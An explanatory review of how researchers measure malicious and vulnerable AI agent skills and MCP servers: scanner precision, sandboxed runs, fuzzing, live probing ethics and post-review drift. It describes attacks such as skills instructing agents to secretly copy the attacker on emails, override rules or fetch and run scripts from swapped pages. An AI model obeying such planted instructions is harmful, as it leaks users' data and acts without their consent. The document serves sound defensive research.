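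When only one of the five scanners flags a skill, the other four may have missed a real problem, or the one may have raised a false alarm. The number of flags alone doesn't show which happened. Requiring all five to agree would remove most false alarms, but it would also exclude any malicious skill that even one scanner missed.

### Checking the flags by hand

*After the Party* tested both explanations on ClawHub using human judgements. Two reviewers with five and seven years of relevant experience labeled 180 skills without seeing the scanner results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 warranted human review. A skill could warrant review because of privacy or financial concerns even if it wasn't malicious, but not just because it had a powerful ability.

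| Scanner | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on a language model | 67% | 61% | 19% |
| Pattern-based | 75% | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% | 15% |

Between a quarter and a half of each scanner's flags were wrong, and each scanner missed at least 39% of the skills that deserved review.

Correcting a scanner's flag rate for precision but not recall can make the estimate worse. The researchers drew their sample from a pool of 276 skills, and their figures imply that the scanner based on a language model flagged about 35% of the pool. Multiplying that rate by the scanner's precision gives 35% × 0.67 ≈ 24%. Dividing the result by its recall of 0.61 gives about 39%, the share that the reviewers' labels imply. The raw flag rate was closer to that share than the 24% was, because the scanner's false alarms nearly cancelled out the skills it missed.

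Combining the scanners helped less than one would expect from tools that look for different things. Together, the three flagged 122 of the 276 skills. The published rates imply that about 70 of those flags were correct, and that the scanner based on a language model found about 65 of these on its own. The other two added about 25 flags, of which roughly 5 were correct. These are rough figures from a small sample, and VirusTotal would probably do better on a sample with more malware, which it is designed to find.

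The sample of 276 skills also excludes anything new or recently updated, because the researchers needed the exact files the scanners had examined and had them only for skills in a March archive that had not changed by June. The rates may therefore not hold for the rest of the marketplace.

The reviewers' results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Scanners look for different things, and many of their flags are wrong. Whether scanners overcount depends on what the researcher is counting. *After the Party* estimates that 39% of its pool deserved a closer look, near the share the scanners flagged, but far fewer skills on ClawHub are malicious.

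### Reading a flagged skill together with its repository

A person who investigates a flag usually looks at the project that the skill came from. A command that deletes cloud servers looks alarming in a lone SKILL.md file, but is normal in the repository of a tool for managing cloud servers. *Context Matters* tested whether a program could make this check:

1. The researchers started with skills that both the Cisco scanner and their GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged as high risk. Counting each skill once for every repository it appeared in, there were 8,153 cases.
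2. They left out all ClawHub skills, which have no linked repository, and skills in a repository's top folder.
3. They drew 3,000 cases at random and managed to download the repositories for 2,887.
4. A language model compared each skill with the repository's README file, which describes the project, and up to three other files. It judged whether the skill fitted the project and whether the repository itself looked malicious.
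5. The researchers combined this judgement with the repository's age, size, activity and popularity to get a score for how well the project supported the skill.

Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious. In these, the skill fitted its repository, but the repository itself looked suspicious and was not a security tool. About 72% of the skills matched the general subject of their repository at least moderately, but only 38.5% resembled its code at least moderately.

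The check cost about one cent per case, or a fifth of a cent when the model provider could reuse text it had already processed, and about $24 for the whole sample. At one cent each, checking all 79,735 skills listed on skills.sh would cost about $800, so a marketplace could afford to repeat the check regularly, at least for new and popular skills.

The check's accuracy is much less clear. Two people reviewed 20 of the flagged repositories by hand. Two repositories had disappeared, and both reviewers judged the other 18 harmless. This supports the claim that many flags were false alarms, but with a sample this small, up to about 18% of the flagged repositories could still be malicious. The sample also cannot show whether the check would recognise a malicious repository, because it did not contain one, so the study has no measure of recall.

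The definition of "suspicious" may also have excluded some malicious skills. A harmful skill in an unrelated or nearly empty repository would not fit its surroundings, so it would not be among the 15. The researchers gave 121 cases low scores for support from their repository, but did not count them as suspicious for that reason. The study also left out ClawHub, where the ClawHavoc campaign took place, so the 0.52% does not cover the marketplace with the best-documented attacks.

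The main objection, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a skilled attacker could write convincing documentation and code and hide the harmful part elsewhere. The model read at most 100 lines from each of the three extra files, so there would be plenty of room to hide it. An attacker can also use a language model to produce a believable project in minutes.

An attacker could also copy a real project and add one harmful skill, as in the campaign on skills.sh, or take over an honest developer's account. In a hijacked repository the documentation, code and history would be genuine, so the skill would probably get a high score. The check is therefore more useful for explaining why a scanner flagged a careful developer's skill than for clearing a skill from someone who may be trying to evade it.

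## Running the apps to confirm what they do

A harmful skill can have convincing documentation, but it still has to do its damage at some point. Researchers can run it in an isolated environment and record which files it opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. If it sends a planted password to an unfamiliar server, they no longer have to guess whether a suspicious line of code works or what it is for. Running an app also reveals code that is not in its original files, such as malware that a skill downloads after installation.

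Harmful behaviour during a run is strong evidence against an app, but an uneventful run is only weak evidence that the app is safe, because it shows only what happened that time.

### Why it is hard to run thousands of apps

Many apps don't work without an account or a paid key for the service behind them. This is partly why the test of malicious companion tools with Chord covered only 66 of the 281 tools collected. A selection like this leaves out many commercial services.

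Testing an app can also have real side effects. An app that sends email will send it to someone, and an app that manages cloud servers may delete one. Researchers can open test accounts, but they need a separate one for each service.

The model also behaves differently from one run to the next. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, had a language model write prompts for 200 series of tool calls, each meant to make an agent carry out one series. Only 9.5% of the prompts worked five times in a row. A harmful instruction can be just as unreliable. If it takes effect in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

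1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an instruction causes harm in 20% of runs, five runs have a 67% chance of showing the harm at least once, and it takes 14 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Five runs without harm are statistically compatible with an instruction that works up to 45% of the time.

Repeating a test does not help if the harm depends on a condition the test never meets. Liu, Chen and colleagues, who confirmed the 157 malicious skills, describe one called Stealth Ops. It downloads its second part only if it has administrator rights, the machine's name suggests a company's live system, and it is outside working hours. A test run from an ordinary account at noon would not trigger the download.

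### A procedure for a test run

To test the hobbyist's weather skill, researchers could take these steps:

1. Install the skill in a disposable virtual machine or container that has no access to anyone's real files or accounts.
2. Connect it to a real host, and note the host's version, the model and the permissions.
3. Add a fake mailbox and fake credentials, each containing a unique string that appears nowhere else.
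4. Write down what will count as confirmation, such as one of those strings leaving the machine.
5. Give the agent a task that the skill advertises, such as making a packing list for Oslo, without mentioning email.
6. Record every file opened, program started, network connection and tool call.
7. Run the same task without the skill, to see what the agent does anyway.
8. Repeat both runs several times, then vary the task, model, date and user privileges.

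The network is the hardest part to set up. Without a connection, the skill cannot fetch a forecast and malware cannot download its harmful part, but if the connection is open, the malware might attack other people. Researchers can send the traffic through a gateway that records it and imitates the outside services where possible. They also need to record data inside the machine before the app encrypts it, or they may not recognise the planted strings.

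The decision in step 4 matters because many actions are ambiguous. If the skill emails the travel plan to an outside address as a backup, a researcher who sets the rule after seeing this could justify either verdict.

*AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that applies a policy written before the run. It labels each risky action as attempted, executed, failed, blocked or unknown, because an agent may report that it has written a file when the call failed. If a required record is missing, the program gives no verdict. In 86% of 120 cases that people had already judged, it got the whole diagnosis right and cited the necessary evidence. It relies on the host's records, so it would miss any unrecorded action.

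### How 98,380 skills became 157

Liu, Chen and colleagues could not review every skill in their collection by hand, so they narrowed it down in stages.

| Stage | What the researchers did | Skills left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Copied 25,187 skills listed on skills.rest and 73,193 on skillsmp.com | 98,380 |
| Scan | Searched for 14 suspicious patterns, with GPT-5.2 reading the instructions | 4,287 |
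| Test runs | Ran each remaining skill in a container and looked for warning signs | 762 |
| Review | Had two researchers examine the records and code independently | 157 |

The researchers planted fake keys in the containers and recorded network traffic, file access and calls to the operating system. They started each skill through its documented entry points and with requests that a language model wrote from the skill's description. They ran each skill three to five times with different inputs, under a 60-second limit.

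Four behaviors counted as warning signs: sending out the planted credentials, contacting an undocumented address, decoding hidden code, and unexpectedly using administrator rights. A skill counted as malicious only if both reviewers rated it at least probably malicious. Of the 762 skills, 605 (79%) did not meet this standard. Most of these were honest tools that do risky things, such as password managers and security testing programs. A person therefore still needs to interpret the warning signs from a run.

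The process took about 72 hours on one large server. Running all 98,380 skills for a minute each, one after another, would have taken 68 days. The scan saved most of that time, but it also meant the researchers never ran any malicious skill that matched none of their patterns.

The researchers report 99.6% precision for the whole process, but the test was easy. They compared 150 of their confirmed malicious skills with 150 skills that the scan had not flagged, which left out harmless skills that look suspicious.

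The runs also seem better suited to testing scripts than written instructions. The paper describes containers with Linux, Python and JavaScript but names no agent program that followed the skills' instructions inside them. Yet 84% of the harmful elements the researchers labeled were in SKILL.md files. They may have judged some skills more by reading the instructions than by watching them take effect.

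### How many malicious skills the runs missed

To find out what they had missed, the researchers examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. They classified 93.2% as dormant malware whose trigger did not go off within 60 seconds, 4.9% as legitimate security tools and 1.9% as attacks that their tests missed. Taken literally, this means the two marketplaces had more than 4,000 malicious skills, about 4% of the total instead of 0.16%.

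The 93.2% figure is too doubtful to use as an estimate. The candidates had only matched a pattern, as many legitimate skills do, and the same paper describes the number of dormant threats among them as unknown. The 157 are a sound minimum, and the true number is probably higher.

### Two kinds of attacker and one large campaign

Liu, Chen and colleagues found two main strategies among the 157 skills. They call 110 of the skills (70%) data thieves. These download and run code from the attacker's server, and most also collect passwords or keys. Another 16 (10%) are agent hijackers, which contain instructions for the agent to override its rules. Eight skills used both strategies, and 23 used neither.

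One hijacker, an email skill, told the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of every message, without asking or telling the user. Another, a Slack skill, banned the agent from using the tool for asking the user questions. A monitor that checks only for suspicious downloads would miss both.

A single actor published 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1%. Each was presented as a tool for a different brand, across 15 industries. All 85 contained the same 26 lines, including a promise that the user's credentials were never transmitted, but their setup command ran a script from the attacker's server.

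This campaign skews the overall figures. At least 83 of the 118 skills that ran remote scripts belonged to this actor, so at most 35 of the other 72 malicious skills ran them. Data thieves therefore made up less than half of the malicious skills outside the campaign. A filter for the shared lines would have caught more than half of the confirmed malicious skills but missed most of the other attackers.

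One malicious skill was a copy of a legitimate presentation skill with three added lines that told the agent to run a "backup" script, which secretly uploaded the user's files. The two versions shared 98.3% of their text. A reviewer could easily overlook the change, but a test run with a marked presentation would show the file leaving the machine.

### Why malicious skills found in the wild make a poor test set

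Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub. They started from public reports, searched for other skills by the same accounts, and recovered deleted ones from the edit histories of code repositories. Two researchers confirmed each skill by reading it. The collection turned out to be very uniform:

| Feature | Skills, out of 703 |
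|---|---|
| Installed malware as their main harmful action | 609 (86.6%) |
| Used a fake prerequisite, as ClawHavoc did | 607 (86.3%) |
| Came from just two accounts | 569 (81%) |
| Targeted cryptocurrency | 247 (35%) |
| Attacked the agent's goals, identity or instructions | 12 (1.7%) |

A scanner can do well on this collection by recognising one kind of attack. To show this, the researchers also tested 12 scanner configurations on a broader set of 3,944 malicious skills. Each scanner's recall depended heavily on the set:

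| Scanner | Recall on the broader set | Recall on the 703 wild skills |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% |
| Cisco with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% |

VirusTotal detected 99.3% of the skills found in the wild that installed malware, but only 3 of the 33 that mainly stole credentials. It would probably do badly if attackers changed their methods.

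The broader set contains the 703 wild skills, 27 samples from existing scanners' test suites, and 3,214 skills the researchers made by adding known kinds of attack to benign skills. They listed the expected effects of each attack in advance, such as contact with a particular address. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, then loaded each skill in a container and received a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. The researchers kept a skill if the records showed an expected effect, or if a language model judged with enough confidence that one had occurred.

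About 94.5% of the attacks in code passed this check, compared with 75.8% of the attacks in written instructions. A skill also passed if the agent noticed the harmful instruction and refused it, so the second figure does not measure how often the attacks succeeded. Researchers testing an unfamiliar app cannot list its effects in advance, so they need general rules like the four warning signs that Liu, Chen and colleagues used.

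One language model wrote all the generated skills, and the researchers chose how many of each kind to include. Recall on the broader set depends on that choice, just as recall on the wild set depends on a few attackers' habits. Separate results for each kind of attack are more useful than the total for either set.

### Testing 414 live MCP servers

Researchers can run a skill on their own machines, but an MCP server with private code runs only on its owner's machine. In July 2026, Padilla, an independent researcher, tested servers that were already on the public internet. Padilla found 640 and ran the full set of tests on 414 of them.

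Padilla wrote a program called Corvus with 34 kinds of test. Thirteen examine what a server declares about itself, and 21 send it requests. The requests include file paths that point outside the permitted folder, commands hidden in tool arguments, and malformed messages meant to make the server reveal internal details. Padilla reviewed the stronger findings by hand and tried to reproduce the most serious ones on the live server.

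The study reports 68 flaws. Three of them show what the tests involved:

- A document-search server passed its search text straight to a database. Padilla sent a fragment that makes a database return every record, and the reply was much longer than normal.
- A document-processing server fetched any address it received. Padilla gave it the internal address where Amazon's cloud computers get their credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds in the comparison test.
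- A server with its own language model copied tool arguments into that model's instructions, so a caller could add new ones.

The evidence is stronger for the database flaw than for the address flaw. A long delay can mean that a connection timed out, so the 11.9-second delay suggests that the server tried to contact the address but doesn't show that it could read credentials there. Padilla stopped at that point to avoid collecting any credentials.

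The 68 flaws are also much better supported than the study's other counts. The results table lists 380 servers with weak authentication and 275 other findings, including tool poisoning on 47 servers and command injection on 38. Padilla has not measured the tests' precision or recall and asks readers to treat these counts as estimates. Kraishan's scan of registered servers found no obvious tool poisoning, so the 47 cases especially need checking by hand. The study also counts 687 tools that could run system commands without a login, but it identified them from their names, descriptions and argument lists.

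The 414 servers are about 2% of the more than 21,000 that Censys counted in May. Padilla could test only servers that were online, accepted requests without a login and answered in the expected format, so they are not a random sample. Many servers also disappeared between runs. One server could have several of the 68 flaws, so 68 divided by 414 is not the share of servers with a flaw. Padilla also made the final judgements alone, and acknowledges that this could have introduced bias.

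### The ethics of probing live servers

Padilla followed the Menlo Report, an ethical framework for internet security research. The study limited the number of simultaneous connections and left out tests meant to overload a server. Padilla used no credentials, sent only harmless commands to tools that run commands, and told maintainers about the flaws before publishing the details.

These limits reduced the risk, but the server owners had not agreed to the tests. A server without a login may be open by mistake, and a request that makes its database return every record goes beyond ordinary use, even if nobody reads the reply. Corvus also sent test inputs to every tool a server offered, whereas Pouryousef and colleagues called only tools that appeared to be read-only.

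The main argument for live testing is that attackers can send the same requests, and owners may not learn of a flaw any other way. This argument is strongest for tests that cannot change anything. For more intrusive tests, researchers can run their own copy of the server if its code is public, or ask the owner's permission if it is not.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *MCPZoo* how far the use of copies can go. They collected 129,059 servers, of which 56,053 were distinct, and got 16,356 running and responding. Those 16,356 may include duplicates, so they cover at most 29% of the distinct servers. Chen and eight co-authors (2026) have since described a version of MCPZoo built with a system of several AI agents. They argue that most of what people know about the risks of MCP servers comes from scanners applied to a small number of cases, and that it is unclear how reliable those results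 are.

A copy is safer to test, but it can differ from the live server in its settings, data and connected accounts.

### Automated testing of whole agents

Some researchers look for flaws by fuzzing, which means automatically sending a program many varied inputs and watching for unsafe behaviour. Most of this work tests open-source agents and their built-in tools, not marketplace add-ons. The same methods could work on agent apps whose code is public.

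*LLMSmith* was an early program of this kind. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2023) describes how it finds and confirms flaws that let an attacker run code on an app's server through a prompt. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) summarises what appears to be an early version of the work, which found 13 flaws in six toolkits for building LLM apps and vulnerabilities in 17 of the 51 apps tested.

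*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) brought fuzzing to agents with AgentFuzz. The tool uses knowledge of an agent's code to steer prompts towards risky operations. The flaws it found have received 23 CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of known flaws.

These programs tested mainly for a single unsafe tool call. Wu, Nan and colleagues built ChainFuzzer to find harm that takes several calls. For example, an agent might search the web for a software fix, download it, save it and run it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger run code on the user's machine through a web page.

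ChainFuzzer works backwards from dangerous operations. In 20 popular agents with 998 tools, it found 199 tools whose inputs could reach such an operation, then 2,388 sequences of tool calls that could lead to one. For each sequence, it revised the prompt to try to get the agent to complete the sequence five times in a row, and succeeded for 2,213 of them. Finally, it added attack text and checked whether the dangerous operation took place.

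This process confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 agents, and 302 of the flaws (83%) required more than one tool. In 225 cases the attack text came from the agent's user, which matters most when the agent runs on somebody else's server. In the other 140 it came from outside content, such as a web page, so the attack could harm an innocent user. The prompts spelled out the steps, and ChainFuzzer changed the attack text when the model refused it, so the results show what a determined attacker could do but don't measure how often ordinary use goes wrong.

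Testing the 20 agents took 68 hours, or about four minutes per tool, and used 120.8 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. The MCP servers in Stein's collection had about nine tools each, so testing the 21,643 servers in the official registry at the same rate would take one computer about a year and a half. A university group could spread the work over many computers, but it would still lack accounts for many of the services.

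Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, use a map of an agent's components and built-in protections to choose what to test. They reported 44 flaws in five coding agents, including Aider and Cline, and triggered every one in a running agent. Their program proposed 70 attack routes, of which 26 (37%) did not lead to a confirmed flaw. The program took about 40 minutes per agent.

The paper also compares its program with two others on Langflow, a tool for building agents. Its program found 11 flaws and AgentFuzz found 3, while Agent Audit, which only reads code, found none that the researchers could confirm. The paper's headline claim of finding 3.67 times as many flaws as AgentFuzz comes from this one comparison.

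AgentDoS, a program described in *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026), looks for a different kind of harm by using prompts to make an agent consume excessive resources. It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents. Researchers can safely run tests like this only on their own copies of an agent, since a successful test could shut down someone else's service.

### Sampling from 234 million pairs

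Testing every app alone would still miss attacks in which one app misuses another that the user has connected. The number of possible pairs among the 21,643 servers in the official registry is

21,643 × 21,642 / 2 = 234,198,903

At one minute each, testing every pair of apps once would take one computer about 446 years. There are also about 1.7 trillion groups of three, and each combination can behave differently with another model or task. Researchers therefore have to choose which combinations to run.

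| How to choose | Tests needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 3,000, for example | Rare harmful pairs |
| All pairs of the 100 most used servers | 4,950 | New or obscure malicious apps |
| Tools whose data can reach a dangerous operation | Depends on the tools | Influence through descriptions, and apps with private code |
| Every server with the same set of fake apps | 21,643 | Apps that target one particular competitor |

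Random sampling supports only a weak claim about all pairs. If none of 3,000 random pairs caused harm, the true share of harmful pairs would probably be below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 234,000 pairs. Most random pairs are also combinations that nobody uses.

Testing popular servers covers more real users. Testing all 4,950 pairs of the top 100 would take about 83 hours at one minute per pair. Download counts are a poor guide to which servers people use together. The public configuration files that Tounoussi and colleagues collected would be a better source, because some of them list several servers that one project connects.

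ChainFuzzer narrows the choice of tool combinations by following data from one tool to the next. The 20 agents it was tested on had at least 48,800 possible ordered pairs of tools and more than two million ordered triples, but it kept only 2,388 sequences. A manual check of 200 of these found 91.5% completely correct. The method would miss the weather app's offer to check dates in outgoing messages, because only the tool's description, not its code, links it to the mail app.

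Connecting every server to the same set of fake apps avoids testing pairs. The set could include a mailbox, a file store and a calendar, all filled with marked data. One run per server would take about 15 days on one computer, and ten runs each would take five months. Any server that caused marked emails to leave the mailbox during an unrelated task would be worth investigating, whichever mail app its real users have.

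A sensible study would run this test on every server it can start, then test combinations from real configuration files and a small random sample. It should report the three results separately, because a rate among popular pairs is weak evidence about obscure ones. An app that passes all three tests could still behave differently with another model or after its developer publishes an update.

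## Tracking apps that change after they are examined

A test result applies to an app as it was on the day of the test. Afterward, the developer may publish new code, move the server to another address, or edit a web page that the app tells the agent to read. The app may also change owners or disappear. Researchers call such changes drift, and a study that examines each app only once can't detect them.

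### One group of skills on three dates

The copied skills on skills.sh, which had more than 1.7 million installs, were harmless when they first appeared. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what happened from archived web pages and the edit history of the attacker's code repository:

- **2 July 2026:** The attacker copied the whole public repository of an AI tool called Paperclip into an account with a nearly identical name.
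- **5 July:** The skills appeared on skills.sh. Their files were still exact copies of the originals, and one skill already showed 2,264 installs.
- **6 July:** The attacker added harmful code elsewhere in the repository.
- **11 July:** The attacker put a harmful setup guide in seven places in the repository. The skills told agents to follow this guide when they needed to install Paperclip. The skills were on the marketplace's trending list that day.
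- **2 August:** Zenity had reported the skills, and Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours.

A researcher who collected these skills on 8 July would have found harmless files. The same search would have found malware on 20 July and nothing on 5 August. Each result would have been correct for its date.

The install total also includes installs made before 11 July, while the skill files were still clean. Removing the listings left copies on users' machines, and TechRadar notes that users have to delete those themselves.

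The same attacker published two harmful packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Others reported the first within two hours and the second within one, but the skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned harmful. The packages were harmful from the start, so a check at upload could catch them, but a check of the skill files on 5 July could not have found anything.

### A clean skill that linked to a changing page

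The security company AIR showed in a test that an attacker does not even have to edit the skill. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill for building landing pages with a Google design tool and got it accepted into a repository with about 36,000 stars. The skill then appeared with that repository's stars, and AIR promoted it with an Instagram ad.

The skill told the agent to get all setup instructions from documentation at a web address that AIR controlled. At first that address led to Google's real documentation, and every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, rated the skill safe. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

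AIR, which sells a managed skill marketplace, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed the number, and *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes it to the company. The skills.sh marketplace lists what appears to be the same skill, *brand-landingpage* (2026), with 27,500 installs. That count makes AIR's figure plausible but doesn't confirm it, because install counts can include repeats and not every install leads to a run.

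The attack did not require any change to the skill's own files, so a researcher who compared them before and after the swap could have found no difference. Detecting this kind of change requires saving the linked pages too.

### What the MCP registry's history records

The official MCP registry keeps every published version of a server's record, so researchers can measure drift across thousands of servers. As part of the registry census, Kraishan compared the descriptions, packages and remote addresses in successive versions for the 8,900 servers that had more than one.

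| Change between versions | Servers, out of 8,900 |
|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 (36.4%) |
| Package added | 991 (11.1%) |
| Remote address added | 924 (10.4%) |
| Package removed | 840 (9.4%) |
| Remote address removed | 586 (6.6%) |
| Remote address moved to a different host name | 370 (4.2%) |

In total, 4,547 servers (51.1%) changed at least one of these. Kraishan calls a change silent if the meaning or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Of the servers, 40.6% had at least one silent change.

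Both figures are less alarming than they first appear. Every rewritten description counts as a silent change, and about nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had rewritten their description at least once. The registry limits descriptions to 100 characters, and a rewrite may only fix a typo. The 51.1% also excludes the 12,743 servers that had published only one version and so had no change to measure. Across the whole registry, 21% of servers changed.

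Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed that day. But the time seems to run from a server's first publication, so the figure more likely reflects developers correcting mistakes on launch day, and someone who installs the server a month later gets the corrected version.

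### How quickly a snapshot ages

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* gives a better estimate of how fast a study goes out of date, because it follows all the servers in the registry at a given moment, including those that never publish a second version. Within 30 days, 11.9% of servers had changed some part of their record and 3.3% had changed their description. Within 89 days, 19.1% and 6.9% had, though these later figures come from fewer independent groups of servers.

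It is easy to get a much higher number from the same data. On a typical day, 1.465% of servers changed. If each server had that chance of changing every day, the share that changed within 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8%

This is three times the measured share. The formula assumes that changes are spread evenly, but the most active 5% of servers made 61% of the changes, and about three quarters of servers never changed during the 89 days.

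A finding about registry descriptions therefore stays current for months for most servers, but this is weak evidence of how long a finding about a server's code or tools does.

### Changes the registry cannot show

The registry's format has no field for tool definitions, so its version history cannot show when they change. If the hobbyist runs the weather app as a remote server and adds an instruction about the user's email to the forecast tool's description, the registry record and the version number stay the same.

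Researchers can measure these changes only by examining the servers themselves. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers from npm. Of the tools in the first versions, 32.5% had changed by the latest version and 22.1% were gone. Changes to tool descriptions, where tool poisoning attacks hide instructions, were among the most common. These servers averaged 18 versions each, compared with 3.4 in the official registry, so they probably changed more than most.

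*ProbeID* (2026) describes a test of live behaviour in which a program repeatedly sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days and compared the answers. Seven tools gave different answers from day 22 onwards, while every server's recorded version number stayed the same. A different answer does not always mean the code changed, since a forecast tool should give a new answer each day. But a user who relied on the version number would have had no sign of any change.

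### Servers that moved to another host name

In a rug pull, an app gains users' trust and then turns harmful. The 370 servers that changed the host name in their remote address, the part of the address that identifies the machine (as in weather.example.com), are the closest thing to this in the registry. After the change, the same registry name leads to a different machine, which may then receive the user's requests and login tokens. The protocol provides no way to notify users who have already installed the server.

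Most of these moves are probably harmless, since developers often start on a free cloud platform and later buy their own domain or switch to a cheaper provider. Kraishan does not claim that any of the 370 were malicious and thinks most were routine. But the registry record looks the same whether the developer moved the server or someone took over the account and pointed the record elsewhere. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need other evidence, such as a note about the move in the project's code repository or a shared owner for the two domains.

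### Drift and severe findings

Among the 6,699 servers that had several versions and code to scan, Kraishan found that those with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity scanner finding. If 10% of the servers without silent changes had such a finding, for example, this odds ratio would mean that about 25% of the servers with silent changes had one, which is about 2.5 times the share, not 2.96 times.

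The association does not show that changing a server makes it less safe. Kraishan suggests that both result from careless development. There are other possible explanations:

- Larger projects tend to have more findings, and they may also publish more versions. The 2.96 does not adjust for the amount of code.
- A server with a remote address has one more thing that can change, and it is also more likely to have the most common high-severity problem, a network connection without a login.
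- The findings are raw scanner flags, and false alarms may be more common in some kinds of projects than in others.

The association is also not evidence of malice, since most of the findings were ordinary configuration mistakes. It could still help someone with limited time decide which servers to check first, because anyone can see registry changes without access to the code.

### Permissions that outlast an update

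Drift matters more when the user's approval carries over to the new version. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found this could happen in all seven agent programs they tested, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They wrote a harmless tool, such as one that tidies text, and got it approved. They then replaced its code with a version that did the same job but also something the user had not asked for. The tool's name, description and arguments stayed the same.

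The extra actions used only fake data and the researchers' own services. In different tests, the tool sent out a planted credential, placed an order through a test service, or overwrote a file. On average, the extra action succeeded in 97.6% of attempts, and the agent still completed the user's task in 95.9%. The model received only a normal call and result because the extra action took place inside the tool. Some of the programs asked the user to confirm each call, but this did not cover the code that the tool ran.

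The researchers added a code review, which was not a feature of the agent programs, before a tool's first use. It kept the harmful version out in all 105 rounds in which that version came first. When the clean version came first, the harmful one arrived as an update and nobody reviewed it.

Most of the tests ran on one small model, GLM-5.3-Flash, but a stronger model would probably not have helped, since the harmful code never passed through the model. The study shows that the gap exists but doesn't measure how often anyone exploits it. It also doesn't show how quickly a real update would reach users, because the researchers wrote all the tools and installed the updates themselves.

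### Skills whose repository can change hands

An app can also change without its author doing anything, as could have happened to the 121 skills whose GitHub repositories were open to takeover. *Context Matters* reports that the researchers tested for this by registering the abandoned account names and entering the old repository names to see whether GitHub would accept them. They stopped before creating the repositories, so existing links kept working. They have held on to the account names so that no attacker can claim them.

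The researchers had to register each account by hand, so they checked only repositories with at least five stars. The true number of exposed skills is probably higher. The exposed skills they found on skills.sh had few downloads, with a median of 25 and a maximum of 2,032. GitHub blocks the reuse of names once a repository becomes popular enough, which protects the best-known projects. ClawHub is much less exposed to this problem because it stores the skills itself.

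### Servers that disappear

Some apps disappear between measurements, and others stay online long after their developers have abandoned them. In July 2026, Padilla found 464 working MCP servers on the public internet. Three days later, 193 of them (41.6%) no longer responded, probably because they were test deployments, cloud services that start on demand, or developers' laptops that had gone offline.

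Liu, Hu and colleagues found a much slower decline. They checked 1,869 remote servers from Smithery every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth, so 48% were unavailable by the end. The paper's introduction gives the unavailable share as 20.7%, which is the drop in percentage points over the twelve weeks.

The two results differ partly because Smithery's servers are listed products, while Padilla's scan also picked up experiments. Padilla's figure rests on a single repeat check, so it counts a server that was restarting as gone. Compounding the 41.6% loss every three days would be a mistake, as it is with the registry's daily rate of change, because it would imply that fewer than 1% of the servers are left after a month.

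### The bias from studying what is left

If the apps that disappear differ from the ones that stay, a later sample is skewed. This is called survivorship bias, and it can make a result too high or too low.

In Padilla's data, the disappearance of some servers made the remaining ones look riskier as a group. Of the 464 servers, 41 had a critical rating, and 9 of those (22%) disappeared, compared with 43% of the other 423. Critical servers therefore rose from 8.8% of the original group to 11.8% of the survivors, although no server had become more dangerous. Padilla suggests that the risky servers lasted longer because people were using them for real work, but nine disappearances are too few to be sure.

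Malicious skills are the opposite case, because marketplaces remove them when someone reports them. Suppose a marketplace receives 1,000 new skills a month, 10 of them malicious, and removes each malicious skill after one month. Harmless skills stay. At the end of a year:

| What the researcher counts | Malicious | All skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything uploaded during the year | 120 | 12,000 | 1.0% |
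| What is on the marketplace on the last day | 10 | 11,890 | 0.08% |

Malicious skills were 12 times rarer in the snapshot than among uploads. The snapshot would contain about 30 of them if the marketplace had taken three months to remove each one. So if attackers upload the same amount of malware to two marketplaces, the one that removes it more slowly looks worse in a snapshot.

Both shares are correct. The snapshot is closer to the risk of choosing a random skill that day, while the full count is better for estimating how much attackers are doing. Getting the full count requires recovering the removed skills, as MalSkillBench did from the edit histories of code repositories.

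### How a study can measure change

To track the hobbyist's weather app and thousands of others, researchers could follow these steps:

1. Save each app's listing, its files, every page that its instructions link to and, for a remote server, its list of tools.
2. Compute a content hash of each item. This is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one character changes.
3. Repeat this on a fixed schedule for every app on the original list, including those that the marketplace has removed.
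4. When a hash changes, compare the old and new copies and scan the new one.
5. Check a missing app again on several days before recording it as gone.
6. Report how many of the original apps had a problem at any time, as well as how many had it on the last date.

With archived copies, researchers can examine an app after it is removed and check a finding that no longer matches the live version. For dates before the study began, they can often use the registry's version records, the edit histories of code repositories and web archives, as Zenity did.

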